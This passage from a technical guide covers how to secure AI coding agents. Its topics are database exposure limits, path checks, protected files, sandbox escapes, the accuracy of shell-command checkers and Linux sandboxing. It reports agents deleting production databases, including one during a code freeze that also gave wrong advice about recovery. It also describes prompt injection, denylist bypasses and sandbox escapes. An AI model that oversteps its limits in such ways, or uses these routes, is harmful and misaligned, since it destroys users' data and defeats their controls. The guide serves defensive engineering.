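Limits on queries and rows also reduce how much data one conversation can expose. If the shop allows 20 queries per conversation and 100 rows per query, the restricted account without row policies exposes at most 2,000 rows. The fixed query, where the model supplies a number, exposes about 120 rows because each call returns one customer and an average of five orders. An attacker who can start many conversations could still collect the rest of the data.

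Letting the assistant write SQL has little advantage for this customer, because it can fetch all five orders with a fixed query and work out the answer from them. The shop should use that query, take the customer number from the login, and run the query under a restricted account in case the tool has a bug. Model-written SQL would be more useful for a business customer who wants to analyse 3,000 orders, and the row policies would then be worth the extra work.

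The shop might also give an assistant to its support staff. If an employee has 30 open tickets from different customers, policies based on the employee's identity could expose about 180 rows to the assistant. A prompt injection in one ticket could then reveal about 174 rows from the other 29 customers. Limiting the assistant to the customer whose ticket the employee is working on brings the exposure back to about six rows, but the employee can't then use it to compare different customers' tickets.

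### The Replit deletion and separate environments

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was trying out the AI coding service Replit when its agent deleted his live production database. This happened during a code freeze, when the agent was supposed to make no changes. According to Fortune (2025), the agent then told Lemkin that a rollback couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it manually.

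Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent "in development deleted data from the production database", NDTV reported. The code freeze depended on the model following an instruction, and nothing in the database enforced it. The agent also gave mistaken advice about the rollback, which shows why someone should check the backups directly before accepting that data is lost.

Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones. The Stack reported that Masad also announced a planning mode that would let users talk to the agent without risking their code, and said Replit was preparing staging environments (copies for testing changes before release). The separation matters most because it works even if the agent ignores an instruction.

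Similar accidents continued with other tools. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that an agent in the coding tool Cursor deleted a company's database in nine seconds, leaving hardly any time for a person to intervene. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes a July case in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one. Backups restored only part of the data.

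A separate test database doesn't protect production data if the agent can also log in to production. The agent should have no production password in its settings or in any file it can read. Backups need a separate account, since an agent that can delete both the database and its backups can make the loss permanent.

Limiting an agent to a separate test database makes some work harder. Test data may not reproduce a fault that occurs only with real records, and copying real records into the test database exposes them to the agent. Supabase recommends invented or obscured data for development.

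An agent can write and test a change to the database's structure on a development copy. A person can then review the change before a deployment system with its own password applies it to production. Supabase's "branches" provide such copies, but its branching tools also let an agent merge a branch. A team that wants a person to decide whether to merge should leave out the branching tool group and create the copy itself.

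## File paths

A path is text that the operating system follows to find a file, and several paths can lead to the same file. A harness that limits an agent to certain directories has to check where each path leads, because a path that appears to stay inside those directories can lead outside them.

### How a path becomes a file

A path consists of components separated by slashes, and the operating system follows them one at a time. An absolute path starts at the root of the file system. A relative path starts at the program's current directory, so "notes.txt" can mean a different file after the program changes directory. The component ".." means the parent directory.

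Other features of file systems make the destination harder to predict:

- A symbolic link is a file that holds another path. When the operating system reaches one, it continues along that other path, so a link inside the workspace can lead outside it.
- A mount makes a disk or directory appear at a chosen place in the tree. On Linux, one directory can appear in two places this way without any symbolic link.
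- macOS and Windows usually ignore the difference between capital and small letters, while Linux usually doesn't. On most Macs, a rule that protects ".vscode" has to cover ".VSCode" too.
- Windows can keep a short second name for a folder, and it accepts several spellings of a drive's name. In version 2.1.292, Anthropic added some of these spellings to Claude Code's check on commands that delete home directories and drives.

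Before comparing a path with a rule, the harness must convert the path to its canonical form, with every link and ".." resolved. It must have the operating system resolve each link in turn, because editing the path as text can give the wrong directory. For example, if "docs" is a link to /srv/manuals, "docs/.." leads to /srv, but deleting both components from the text gives the directory that contains the link.

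Converting a path to its canonical form doesn't reveal hard links, which give one file two equally valid names. A program can detect them by comparing the identity numbers the file system assigns to files.

Looking up a path can also have side effects. Some paths lead to another computer, and on Windows the lookup alone can send that computer the user's credentials. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's file-reading tools ask the user before reading from such a path, and since version 2.1.292 they ask even when an allow rule applies. In "bypassPermissions" mode they read without asking.

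### Comparing paths by component

If a developer's workspace is /home/ana/shop, a check that only tests whether a path begins with "/home/ana/shop" would also accept /home/ana/shop-archive/prices.txt, a file in an old copy of the project outside the workspace. Claude Code's early check on web hosts had much the same flaw.

The correct method splits both paths into components and checks whether the file's path begins with all the workspace's components, in the same order. If it does, the file is inside the workspace. Here the workspace has the components "home", "ana" and "shop", and the file has "home", "ana", "shop-archive" and "prices.txt". The third components differ, so the file is outside. The comparison should treat letter case as the file system does.

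This works only on canonical paths. The path /home/ana/shop/../notes.txt has the right first three components but leads to a file outside the workspace.

People who write rules can get paths wrong too. In Claude Code's permission rules, a path that begins with one slash starts at a directory that depends on which settings file contains the rule, and an absolute path needs two slashes. A user who denies reading of "/secrets/**" in their general settings protects only a "secrets" directory inside Claude Code's configuration folder, not one in any project. The sandbox's path settings follow the usual convention, where one slash means the root of the file system, so the same path can refer to different places in two parts of one settings file.

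### Symbolic links in Claude Code

When a path passes through a symbolic link, Claude Code checks both the requested path and the file it resolves to. An allow rule applies only if both match, while a deny rule applies if either does. If a user allows reading in a project and denies it in the directory that holds their SSH keys, Claude Code blocks reading a key through a link in the project, because the key's real location is outside the allow rule and matches the deny rule.

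On macOS, /etc is a link to /private/etc. Before version 2.1.268 of Claude Code, a rule that denied reading in /etc didn't apply to a request that used /private/etc. Claude Code now applies such a rule at both locations.

The rules for writing are stricter. If the requested path is itself a link, the editing tools reject the request and give the model the link's target, so that the next request names the real file. If a directory in the path is a link that leads out of the workspace, the mode that normally accepts edits automatically doesn't accept the write. In auto mode, the user decides instead of the reviewing model, unless an allow rule approves the write, and the prompt shows the real destination. Claude Code's file tools also refuse any path they can't resolve, such as one whose links form a loop.

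### The gap between checking and opening

A harness can check a path correctly and still open the wrong file if another program replaces a directory in the path with a symbolic link after the check. A background process left over from one of the agent's earlier commands could do this deliberately, and a package installer rearranging directories could do it by accident. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. DNS rebinding is the same problem with host names.

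Claude Code's file tools reduce the risk by confirming, when they open an approved file, that the path still resolves to the location that passed the check. This matters most when a user takes several minutes to answer a prompt. However, if a program confirms a path and then opens it by name, a much shorter gap remains between those two steps.

The Linux kernel can close the gap by doing the check and the opening in one operation. The program opens the workspace directory once and keeps a handle, which refers to the directory itself and not to its name. It then asks the kernel to open a relative path starting from that handle. Linux man-pages' *openat2(2)* describes the system call for this, available since Linux 5.6. Its main options control how the kernel follows the path:

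| Option | Effect |
|---|---|
| RESOLVE_BENEATH | Fails if any step leads outside the directory, and refuses absolute paths and absolute links |
| RESOLVE_IN_ROOT | Treats the directory as the root of the file system, so absolute links lead to places inside it |
| RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS | Refuses symbolic links anywhere in the path |
| RESOLVE_NO_XDEV | Refuses to cross into another mount |

RESOLVE_BENEATH suits most harnesses best. Relative links that stay inside the workspace still work, and a link that leads outside causes an error. If another program moves directories during the call and the kernel can't be sure that a ".." stayed inside, the call fails and the harness can retry it. The harness must not fall back to an ordinary open, because that would bring the gap back.

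Even operating-system developers have got this wrong. A bug made an earlier FreeBSD option of the same kind ineffective as a security measure, and FreeBSD 13 replaced it with one that works like Linux's. On Linux, the GNU C library has no function for openat2, so C programmers have to invoke the system call directly, which may have discouraged some from using it.

RESOLVE_BENEATH confines a path to one directory but doesn't enforce exceptions inside that directory, such as a read-only ".git" directory. It also can't detect that a file inside the workspace is a hard link to one outside. It protects only the program that uses it, so it can secure a harness's own file tools but not a test runner that opens files without it.

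### Mounting only the permitted directories

For programs that the harness doesn't control, a sandbox can provide a separate file tree. It mounts the workspace as writable and the necessary libraries as read-only, and leaves everything else out. A program then can't reach an omitted file through a link, even by swapping a directory for a link at the right moment, because the file isn't in the tree. On Linux, Claude Code and Codex both use bubblewrap, a program that can build such a tree.

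It is hard to decide which files to leave out of the sandbox. The build fails if a library is missing, but including the whole home directory also exposes the user's keys. The choice is easiest in a container made for one project, where someone has already listed the software it needs. It is harder on a developer's own computer, where the tools may be spread over dozens of directories.

### Why agents can read more than they can write

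Codex has much the same file defaults as Claude Code's sandbox. Commands can write only in the workspace, temporary directories and any places the user adds, but they can read almost anywhere.

One reason for the difference is that a bad write does damage immediately or causes code to run later, whereas reading a file changes nothing. A read becomes harmful when the file's contents reach someone who shouldn't have them, which network limits may still prevent.

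Sandboxes also allow broad read access for convenience. Wiesen recalls in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that before OpenAI built a sandbox for Windows, users had to either approve nearly every command, including ones that only read files, or give Codex full access. The finished sandbox runs commands under separate Windows accounts, which normally can't read the developer's profile directory. OpenAI gave these accounts permission to read that directory, "Program Files" and other common locations because it wanted the sandbox to read whatever the real user could.

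*Restricting Claude Code's sandbox configuration*, published by the software company makandra in July 2026, illustrates the work involved in narrowing read access again. Its configuration blocks commands from reading the home directory, then makes exceptions for the project, Claude Code's own settings, and the files of four development tools: rbenv, nvm, corepack and Playwright. A team with other tools would need a different list.

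Broad read access is risky because a home directory often contains SSH keys, cloud credentials and tokens for publishing packages. An installation script from an unexamined package could read them. If a command prints a key, the harness adds it to the conversation and sends it to the model's provider with the next request. The user then depends on the network controls described earlier to keep the key from an attacker. Codex is safer in this respect because its sandboxed commands have no network access unless the user turns it on.

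### Narrowing what an agent can read

As the University of Vermont warns in its guidance on Claude Code, a control on shell commands doesn't automatically cover the built-in file tools, or the reverse. Anthropic offers several settings, which differ in the routes they cover:

| Claude Code setting | Sandboxed commands | Built-in file tools |
|---|---|---|
| "denyRead" in the sandbox settings | Can't read the listed paths | Not affected |
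| "deny" entries under "credentials" | Can't read the listed files, and don't receive the listed environment variables | Not affected |
| A "Read" deny rule | Can't read the matching paths | Can't read the matching paths, with a few gaps |
| "blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories" | Lose access to the home directory and other places with user files, apart from some exceptions | Refuse paths outside the working directories |

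A "Read" deny rule is the best way to block access to a few known files, because Claude Code also passes the rule to the sandbox. If the sandbox is off, the rule still blocks commands that Claude Code recognises, such as "cat" with a file name, but not a script that opens the file. Claude Code ignores ".claudeignore" files, which some users may expect to hide files from the agent.

The setting that blocks all reading outside the working directories doesn't require a list of secrets, so it also protects a credential file that the user has forgotten. It applies to the file tools even in "bypassPermissions" mode.

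In the sandbox settings, a narrower path takes precedence over a broader one, so a user can deny the home directory and still allow the project inside it, which the permission rules don't support. If the user writes the allowed path as ".", the configuration has to be in the project's settings. In the user's general settings, "." means Claude Code's configuration directory, so the project stays blocked.

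OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a feature, in beta as of mid-2026, that lets Codex users define profiles that mark each path as "read", "write" or "deny". The narrower path takes precedence here too, and if two entries name the same path, "deny" applies. One example profile denies access to the whole disk, then permits access to the workspace and a minimal set of directories that common tools need. OpenAI maintains that set, which spares users much of the work that makandra's approach requires, though a tool installed in the home directory may still need its own entry.

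A profile can also deny access to files by pattern, such as every workspace file whose name ends in ".env", where many projects keep passwords. On Linux and Windows, Codex may have to search for matching files before the sandbox starts, and a setting limits how deep it looks. A matching file below that depth would presumably stay readable, so the limit should be deep enough to cover the project's folders.

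If any configuration file that Codex loads still contains "sandbox_mode", Codex uses the older sandbox settings and ignores the user's default profile, including its deny entries. This doesn't happen if the organisation has set a managed list of permitted profiles. Anyone who moves to profiles should therefore check that a sandboxed command can't read a denied file, using a test file that contains no secrets.

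If a developer's computer holds production credentials, blocking access to the home directory is worth an hour of repairing broken tools. On a machine with no valuable keys, the benefit is smaller, and the developer could reasonably block only the few files that matter. Keeping real tokens out of the sandbox, as the proxies described earlier do, helps in both cases.

### Files that other programs use later

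Limiting writes to the workspace protects the rest of the system only if files in the workspace can't affect anything outside it. Git hooks and agent settings can, as earlier examples showed, and so can project settings that name tasks or programs for an editor to start. An agent that can edit such files can cause an action outside the sandbox that the sandbox would have blocked.

In July, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) reported in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* that Pillar Security had found ways around the security boundaries of Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. Almost every escape worked because the agent could write something that a trusted program outside the sandbox later used. Most of the flaws now have fixes, including one in Cursor 3.0.0 and one in Codex 0.95.0, according to Techzine's *Researchers bypass sandbox security in Cursor, Codex, and Gemini CLI*. Google rated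 its two Antigravity findings as less severe because they depend on a developer trusting a malicious repository, and it did not patch them, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them*. That condition makes an attack harder, but developers often open unfamiliar repositories.

### Protected paths in Claude Code and Codex

The usual fix is to make certain files read-only within a writable directory. The table compares the protected paths in Claude Code's sandbox as of autumn 2026 with those OpenAI listed in 2026 for Codex's default mode.

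| Files | What may use them later | Claude Code's sandbox | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git hooks and settings | Git | "hooks" and "config" inside ".git", and ".gitconfig" | All of ".git" |
| Agent configuration | The harness | ".mcp.json", and the settings, hooks, skills, commands and subagents in ".claude" | ".codex" and ".agents" |
| Editor settings | The editor | ".vscode" and ".idea" | Not listed |
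| Shell startup files | The next terminal session | ".bashrc", ".zshrc" and similar files | Not listed |

Shell startup files are normally in the home directory, where neither sandbox allows writing by default. Protecting them matters when someone starts the agent in the home directory, which makes that directory the workspace.

A commit has to write to the ".git" directory, so Claude Code blocks writes only to the parts that can cause programs to run, and an agent can commit from inside the sandbox. Codex blocks writes to the whole directory, which is simpler and leaves less room for mistakes, but a commit then has to run outside the sandbox, normally with approval.

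Claude Code and Codex differ in the same way on git worktrees, which are extra working copies that share one repository. In a worktree, ".git" is a file that points to a directory elsewhere. Claude Code lets commands write to the shared git directory, except to its hooks and settings. Codex follows the pointer and makes the real directory read-only as well.

Claude Code's sandbox also blocks files that would make the workspace look like a "bare" repository, which keeps git's data at the top level instead of in ".git". Without this rule, git might take its settings from unprotected files in the workspace. Outside the workspace, the sandbox protects most of Claude Code's own directory in the user's home, including its stored login. If a symbolic link appears in place of a protected settings file, the sandbox also blocks writes to the link's target from the next command on.

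No allow rule or writable-path setting can lift these protections. Only turning off file isolation altogether removes them, and a repository's settings can't do that. In Codex, a custom profile that extends the built-in "workspace" profile keeps the protections, but one written from scratch has to restate them to keep them. Users can also add to the list, and one of OpenAI's examples makes ".devcontainer", a folder of settings for development containers, read-only.

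Claude Code's file tools run outside the sandbox, so they need their own list. As of version 2.1.311, their list is longer than the sandbox's because it also includes the configuration of package managers such as npm and Yarn, build tools such as Bazel, Gradle and Maven, and git hook managers such as Husky and pre-commit. A team that uses these tools can add their configuration files to the sandbox's "denyWrite" setting so that shell commands can't change them either.

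An allow rule in a settings file can't approve edits to the paths on this second list in advance. In modes that ask, the user decides each time. For the ".claude" folders, though, the prompt can offer approval for the rest of the session. In auto mode, the reviewing model usually decides. "bypassPermissions" mode skips the prompt, which leaves these files unprotected from the file tools. Some files in ".claude", such as the agent's plans and memory notes, are exempt because the agent needs to write them during normal work.

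Protected paths sometimes block legitimate work. For example, switching to a branch with different editor settings fails inside Claude Code's sandbox because git can't replace the protected files. The model may then offer to run the command again outside the sandbox. The user should check the branch's changes to those files before agreeing, since a stranger's branch could contain the kind of setting that the protection is meant to keep out.

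On Linux, the sandbox also has to stop commands from creating protected files that don't exist yet. While a command runs, it puts an empty, read-only file where each one would be. If something kills the session before it can clean up, these files stay behind, and Claude Code may later be unable to save the user's permission choices. Since version 2.1.257, its diagnostic command has listed the leftover files so that the user can delete them.

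Lists of protected paths are denylists, so a new tool's configuration file is unprotected until someone adds it. Some files can't go on the list because agents often need to edit them to do their task. OpenAI warns that scripts and build steps written by an agent may later run outside the sandbox. For example, an agent that fixes a failing test has to change code, and the developer may then run that code in an ordinary terminal with full access to the computer. To guard against this, the developer can read the changes first or run the tests inside the sandbox.

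## Shell commands

A shell is a program that reads a line of text and starts the programs named in it. Bash, a common shell on Linux, is also a programming language with variables, loops and conditions. When an agent proposes a shell command, the harness has to predict its effects from the text, which often doesn't contain enough information.

### Why a command is hard to judge

The shell rewrites a command line before running it. It divides the line at operators such as "&&", removes quotation marks, replaces variables with their values and expands wildcards into lists of file names. It can also run one command and insert the output into another. The program and arguments that the shell runs may therefore differ from the text that the harness checked. If the harness and the shell divide a line differently, the harness may approve one command while the shell runs two.

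A harness that reads the line correctly still has to work out what each program will do. That depends on:

- The program's arguments. A program for displaying or sorting text may have options that write files or start other programs.
- The environment. Programs take settings from environment variables, and one of these variables tells the shell where to look for programs.
- Configuration files, such as the git settings and hooks described earlier.
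- Code in the workspace. A test runner or build tool carries out whatever the project's files tell it to do.

NVD's *CVE-2026-22708 Detail*, published in January 2026, describes a flaw in the coding tool Cursor that was fixed in version 2.3. Before the fix, Cursor let some commands built into the shell run without being on its allowlist, so a prompt injection could change environment variables that trusted commands rely on.

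*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the last problem. A user asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile, and the agent proposes "make clean && make". The build tool, make, follows instructions in the project's Makefile. In one project, the "clean" step deletes only the build directory, while in another it deletes the source code and the git history, and a check of the command's text can't distinguish the two.

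In *ParseGap*, Li (2026) measured how often a harness's verdict on a command differs from what the command does. Li ran test commands through the unmodified checkers of eight coding agents, and separately ran the same commands in Bash inside an isolated container, recording which programs started and which files changed. All eight agents pass the approved text to a shell, which interprets it again. In one set of 55 harmful cases, every command used only programs that a read-only policy permitted. Every checker allowed at least 9 of these cases, and six of the eight allowed between 39 and 47. Li reported the newly found flaws to the vendors in November 2026 and withheld the details of those not yet fixed.

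Harnesses deal with this problem in four main ways. From weakest to strongest, these are matching patterns in the raw text, parsing the command and asking about unclear cases, starting programs directly without a shell, and replacing the shell with narrow tools.

### Patterns over raw text

The simplest harness compares the command's text with patterns, such as "anything that begins with git push". This is fast and easy to understand. It catches commands written in the form the model usually produces, so it can prevent some mistakes, but it misses the same action written in any other form.

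Denylists are especially easy to bypass because different shell commands can have the same effect. Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, collected 1,709 command denylists from public projects on GitHub. They used a language model to infer which file operations each list was meant to block and to propose other commands with the same effect, then ran those commands in a sandbox to check that they worked. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists missed at least one command that could perform an operation they were meant to block. Some developers had overlooked less familiar commands, while others had left out programs with many harmless uses. Completing a list would have required adding 217 commands on average.

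*GuardFall*, a June 2026 survey by the security company Adversa AI, reported that harmful commands could reach the shell in ten of eleven open-source agents if the model emitted them and automatic execution was on.

Patterns for allowed commands have a different weakness, because matching the first words leaves the rest of the line unchecked. Anthropic warns that patterns meant to restrict a command's arguments are fragile. To limit downloads to certain sites, it recommends blocking the shell's download tools and letting the agent use WebFetch with a rule for each allowed domain. The network allowlist should enforce the same limit, since a deny rule "isn't a security boundary around the program".

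Patterns can also take a lot of work to maintain. *Stop asking me* (2026) describes a developer's week of trying more than 80 patterns in Claude Code. The permission prompts continued, often for lines that combined several commands, and the developer replaced the patterns with a broad permission. A directory check, rather than the patterns, may have caused some of those prompts, so a longer list might not have helped.

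### Parsed commands, with approval for unclear cases

A parser lets the harness judge each command in a line separately. A conservative evaluator works roughly as follows:

1. Parse the whole line by the shell's rules. If any part doesn't parse, or the line is too long to analyse, ask for approval.
2. Split the line at every separator that the shell recognises, including line breaks. Look past simple wrappers such as "time" to find the program that will do the work.
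3. Treat as unclear anything that the shell will compute at run time, such as the value of a variable or a program name taken from another command's output.
4. Judge each nested command separately, by the same steps.
5. Compare each program and its arguments with the command rules, and compare the targets of any redirections with the file rules. Treat an unfamiliar option as unclear.
6. Take the strictest verdict for the whole line. Refuse if any part breaks a rule, ask if any part is unclear or matches no rule, and otherwise run it.

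Suppose the agent proposes `git status && npm test > results.txt`. The evaluator finds two commands and one output file. If the rules allow both commands and let the agent write to that file, the whole line runs. If the file name comes from a variable instead, the destination is unclear, so the evaluator asks for approval, even though the name is probably harmless.

Approving a command requires an exact reading of it and refusing one requires a broad reading, so a single parser has difficulty doing both. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends two parsers. The strict parser approves a command only if it models every character exactly as the shell would, while the permissive parser looks for anything that a deny rule might cover. The paper says its own harness doesn't yet meet this standard. Claude Code makes a similar distinction when a command begins by setting an environment variable.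 A deny rule for the command applies whatever the variable is, but an allow rule applies only if the variable is on a short list of safe ones.

According to Anthropic's October 2026 documentation, Claude Code splits combined commands and requires every part to qualify before the line can run without a prompt. Deny and ask rules also apply to commands nested inside loops or other commands. In Manual mode, the following cases still prompt, even if they involve programs that Claude Code normally treats as read-only:

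- Lines that Claude Code can't fully parse, and any line longer than 10,000 characters.
- An unquoted wildcard with a program such as "find", "sort" or git, because a matching file name could act as an option that writes or runs something.
- Changes to special shell variables, such as the one that controls where the shell looks for programs.
- A move to another directory followed by a git command, since git might run that directory's hooks.
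- A move followed by a redirection, if Claude Code can't determine where the output will go.
- A "find" command that deletes files, writes files or runs other programs.
- A read-only Docker command aimed at a different Docker server.

A general allow rule for "find" doesn't remove the approval prompt for deletion. The user can approve an exact command in advance, but only if it contains no wildcard.

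According to OpenAI, Codex splits a script into separate commands only if it consists of literal words joined by a few safe operators, with no variables or wildcards. This simpler approach leaves less room for parsing errors, but routine scripts may not match any rule.

An approval may also cover later commands, so the harness needs a rule for how much of the command's text to save. When a user permanently approves a line that combines several commands, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part that needed approval, up to five. OpenCode, an open-source agent, uses a dictionary of about 130 entries to determine how many words of a command to save. *Harness Engineering* (2026) reports that approving a git commit in OpenCode permits later commits but not every git command. A language model generated the dictionary, and a wrong entry could make a saved permission too broad.

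The effect on ordinary work depends on how many harmless commands look unclear. Adversa AI praises the open-source agent Continue for an evaluator much like the one above, but expects developers to confirm several harmless commands per session. Even using `$HOME` to refer to the home directory triggers a prompt.

Continue's results also show that this design depends heavily on a person answering the approval prompts. By default, Continue blocked or asked about all 24 harmful commands in Adversa AI's test. With the command-line version's automatic mode on, 18 of the 24 ran or would have run, because that mode skips the prompts. People who see the prompts may not stop many harmful commands either, since Anthropic reports that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't show that users are careless, because most of the requests may have been harmless.

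A checker that parses commands correctly must still check their arguments. Mistral Vibe has hand-written checks for 15 programs, yet it allowed 20 of Li's 55 cases. An early version of Li's defence parsed commands carefully but had no rules for arguments, and it allowed 32.

### Direct execution with an argument list

A harness can start a program directly by giving the operating system the program's name and a list of arguments. No shell interprets the arguments, so "&&" or a quotation mark inside one is plain text. The harness and the operating system use the same list, so they cannot interpret the command differently.

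This protection disappears if the program being run is itself a shell. Codex compares commands as argument lists, but the list typically contains Bash and a whole script as one argument, so Codex also needs a parser.

Without a shell, the agent loses features that developers use constantly, such as sending one program's output to another. Li's ShellPlan restores some of them. It translates a subset of Bash into a plan, checks the plan, and carries out that same plan by starting each program directly. It has a list of permitted options for 20 common utilities and accepts nothing else. It checks again once it knows the values of variables and wildcards. Before running git, it checks that the repository's settings can't start an unexpected program.

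Li proved two properties of this design. First, if ShellPlan doesn't approve a line, it starts none of the line's commands and opens none of the files to which the line redirects output. If it does approve the line, the only programs it starts directly are a few fixed, read-only checks and approved programs that also passed the run-time checks. No part of the line reaches a shell. Second, a line that uses only the 20 utilities can write only to approved redirections, temporary sorting files and git's index, though helpers started by the user's trusted configuration may write elsewhere. The second proof assumes that the utilities behave as specified and that the programs and settings outside the workspace are trustworthy.

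The table compares ShellPlan with some of the agents' own checkers under a read-only policy, using versions from November 2026.

| Checker | Harmful cases allowed (of 55) | Read-only commands held for approval (of 161) | Other commands wrongly allowed (of 316) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen Code | 47 | 3 | 53 |
| Gemini CLI | 41 | 6 | 39 |
| Codex | 39 | 37 | 2 |
| Mistral Vibe | 20 | 28 | 2 |
| Continue | 9 | 18 | 18 |
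| ShellPlan | 0 | 12 | 0 |

More prompts don't necessarily make a checker safer. Codex is strict about shell syntax, so it held back more harmless commands than any other checker. But its rules in this test checked only the start of each command, so it still allowed 39 of the 55 harmful ones. ShellPlan also checks the arguments, so it can accept more of the harmless commands.

In a test with ten models, attacks succeeded in 62 of 90 runs without a checker, 6 with a second model as reviewer, and none with ShellPlan. The reviewing model took about six seconds per task, and ShellPlan took about a thousandth of a second. The six strongest models completed all 36 ordinary development tasks under ShellPlan. Across all ten models and a wider set of tasks, completion fell from 93 to 74 out of 100. Most of the loss came from the weaker models and from tasks designed to call for shell features ShellPlan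 doesn't support.

Results were more uneven on recorded sessions from real projects. ShellPlan accepted 343 of 456 read-only steps in one collection but none of 108 in another, because every command in the second collection began by changing directory, which ShellPlan doesn't support. The current version would be unusable for a developer whose agent writes commands this way, though Li thinks the problem can be fixed.

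Direct execution also can't control what a project's own code does. In the same recorded sessions, 44 of 398 approved steps had effects that the policy forbade, and all 44 were test runs. This is a serious gap because running tests is one of a coding agent's main jobs. ShellPlan is also fairly complicated. Two rounds of auditing found 33 faults, 14 of them security flaws, and a third found a remaining case involving symbolic links. So even without a shell, it is hard to meet Anderson's requirement that a checking mechanism be small enough to analyse completely.

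### Narrow purpose-built tools

The strongest design removes the shell tool and gives the agent a separate tool for each permitted operation. A test tool, for example, might accept only the name of a test from a fixed list. The developer writes the code that starts the test runner, so the model can't choose another program or add an option. As with a fixed database query, the model supplies only values, and the harness can check each one according to its type.

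The tool's code still has to interpret its inputs correctly. *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (Jing, 2026) tested a checker that receives structured actions, such as an operation and its target files, instead of shell text. Two parts of the system interpreted one field differently, so the checker gave opposite verdicts on the same request depending on which part had produced it. A narrow tool can also carry out a harmful request if it is of a permitted type. The test tool runs whatever the test files contain, and an editing tool can replace good code with bad.

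The main drawback is inflexibility. Someone has to write and maintain every tool, and the agent can't handle a problem that none of them covers. This approach is reasonable for a job that repeats, such as running one project's tests each night, but much less practical for an agent that has to investigate unfamiliar faults on a developer's computer.

A dedicated tool adds little security if the shell remains available. OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* includes an instruction to "strictly avoid" the terminal when a dedicated tool exists. This instruction probably makes the agent's work easier to follow, but the model can ignore it. In Claude Code, a deny rule for the whole Bash tool removes the tool from the model's context, and the harness enforces the rule.

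### The dispute over command allowlists

Some security engineers argue that command allowlists only make agents more convenient, and that a sandbox provides the security. On this view, a rule that allows the test command saves the user a prompt and isn't meant to stop an attacker. Lecture slides from UT Austin make a related distinction between the sandbox, which determines what an agent can access, and the approval rules, which determine when it must ask.

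Li's results support the argument. When Codex ran the 55 harmful cases in its read-only sandbox, with no allow rules, none of them made a lasting change to the monitored files. Every text-based checker let some of the harmful cases through.

The usual objection to sandboxes is that they can't stop harmful actions inside their limits, such as deleting failing tests. Jing tested this with 65 scripts and AppArmor, a Linux system that restricts which files a program can use. Without any control, 25 scripts did something the policy should have prevented. An AppArmor profile with the same policy still let 8 of those 25 through, partly because a program that can write in a directory can also ruin its contents. Jing's own checker stopped all 25 and blocked none of the 8 harmless scripts. The test was small and Jing designed it, so the exact numbers may not carry over to other systems.

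Wu and colleagues point out that most harms of this kind, such as "make clean" deleting source code, stay inside the workspace, so by default they would never reach Codex's reviewing model.

This reply shows that a sandbox isn't enough, but not that adding an allowlist would be. An allowlist that permits "make clean" permits it in both projects described earlier. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026), a study of one research group's setup, observes that a permission rule can name a command or a path, and a sandbox rule can name a path, but only an instruction to the model can name a purpose. Deleting source files may be what one user wants and a disaster for another, so a rule about commands or paths can't always separate the two cases. An instruction can separate them, but nothing forces the model to follow it.

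Wu and colleagues built Caper, a system that takes a snapshot of a container and then runs the command in it with the network off. A second model receives the user's request and a short report of what changed. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and sends the agent the reason.

To test whether this helps, they built 102 tasks in which a project's own tool secretly damaged a file, each with a harmless twin that used the same request and command. Without any approval step, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. The results with a reviewing model depended on the information it received:

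| Information for the reviewer | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---:|---:|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predicted effects made the reviewer safer but left it just as likely to block harmless work. Observed effects let it distinguish harmful work from harmless work. On a separate set of 682 tasks, 19.7% ended in harm without approval, 14.8% to 18.8% with five existing systems that judge only text, and 6.7% with Caper.

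Caper's reviews typically took 3.2 seconds, and the sandbox added about half a second for each approved command, so an agent that runs hundreds of commands would be noticeably slower. Caper also can't undo a message to an outside service, so commands that need live network access don't fit the design well. The tests included no attacker who knew about Caper, and a malicious tool could run harmlessly the first time and do damage later.

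The convenience argument holds for allowlists whose commands stay in a sandbox, but not for rules that let a command leave it, as Codex's "allow" rules do. With allow rules for common inspection programs, Codex ran 39 of Li's 55 cases outside the read-only sandbox the user had selected. Li counts this as a defect, although OpenAI documents this effect of "allow". A user who adds such a rule to avoid prompts is therefore also making a security decision.

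It is safest to decide separately whether a command may run and whether it runs in the sandbox, so that allowing a command never removes its sandbox. If a product doesn't offer this, rules that let a command run outside the sandbox should be as narrow as the sandbox exclusions discussed earlier. Inside the sandbox, broader rules are reasonable if the developer can recover the project. A recent server copy that the agent can't change protects against a bad "make clean" more reliably than a longer list of commands.

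## Operating-system sandboxes

To open a file or a network connection, a program must make a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A sandbox limits a program by hiding parts of the system from it, by having the kernel block some of its calls, or by giving it a separate kernel.

### The building blocks

Linux has several features that sandboxes combine:

- Namespaces give a group of processes its own view of part of the system. A mount namespace can contain only chosen directories, a network namespace only chosen connections, and a process namespace only the group's own processes.
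- Control groups limit how much memory, processor time and other resources a group of processes can use.
- Landlock lets a program give up access to files, TCP ports and some channels to other programs. The limits also apply to every program it starts, and none of them can lift the limits later.
- Seccomp filters system calls. It can block a whole type of call, but it can't decide by file name, because the filter sees only the memory address where the name is stored.

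Bubblewrap builds its sandbox from namespaces, so it works without administrator rights only if the system lets ordinary users create them. Ubuntu has restricted this since version 24.04. Anthropic's documentation recommends an exception for bubblewrap alone, which is safer than the setting in OpenAI's documentation that lifts the restriction for every program. On Linux, Claude Code can also use an optional seccomp filter, but only to block Unix sockets, which are channels between programs on the same computer.

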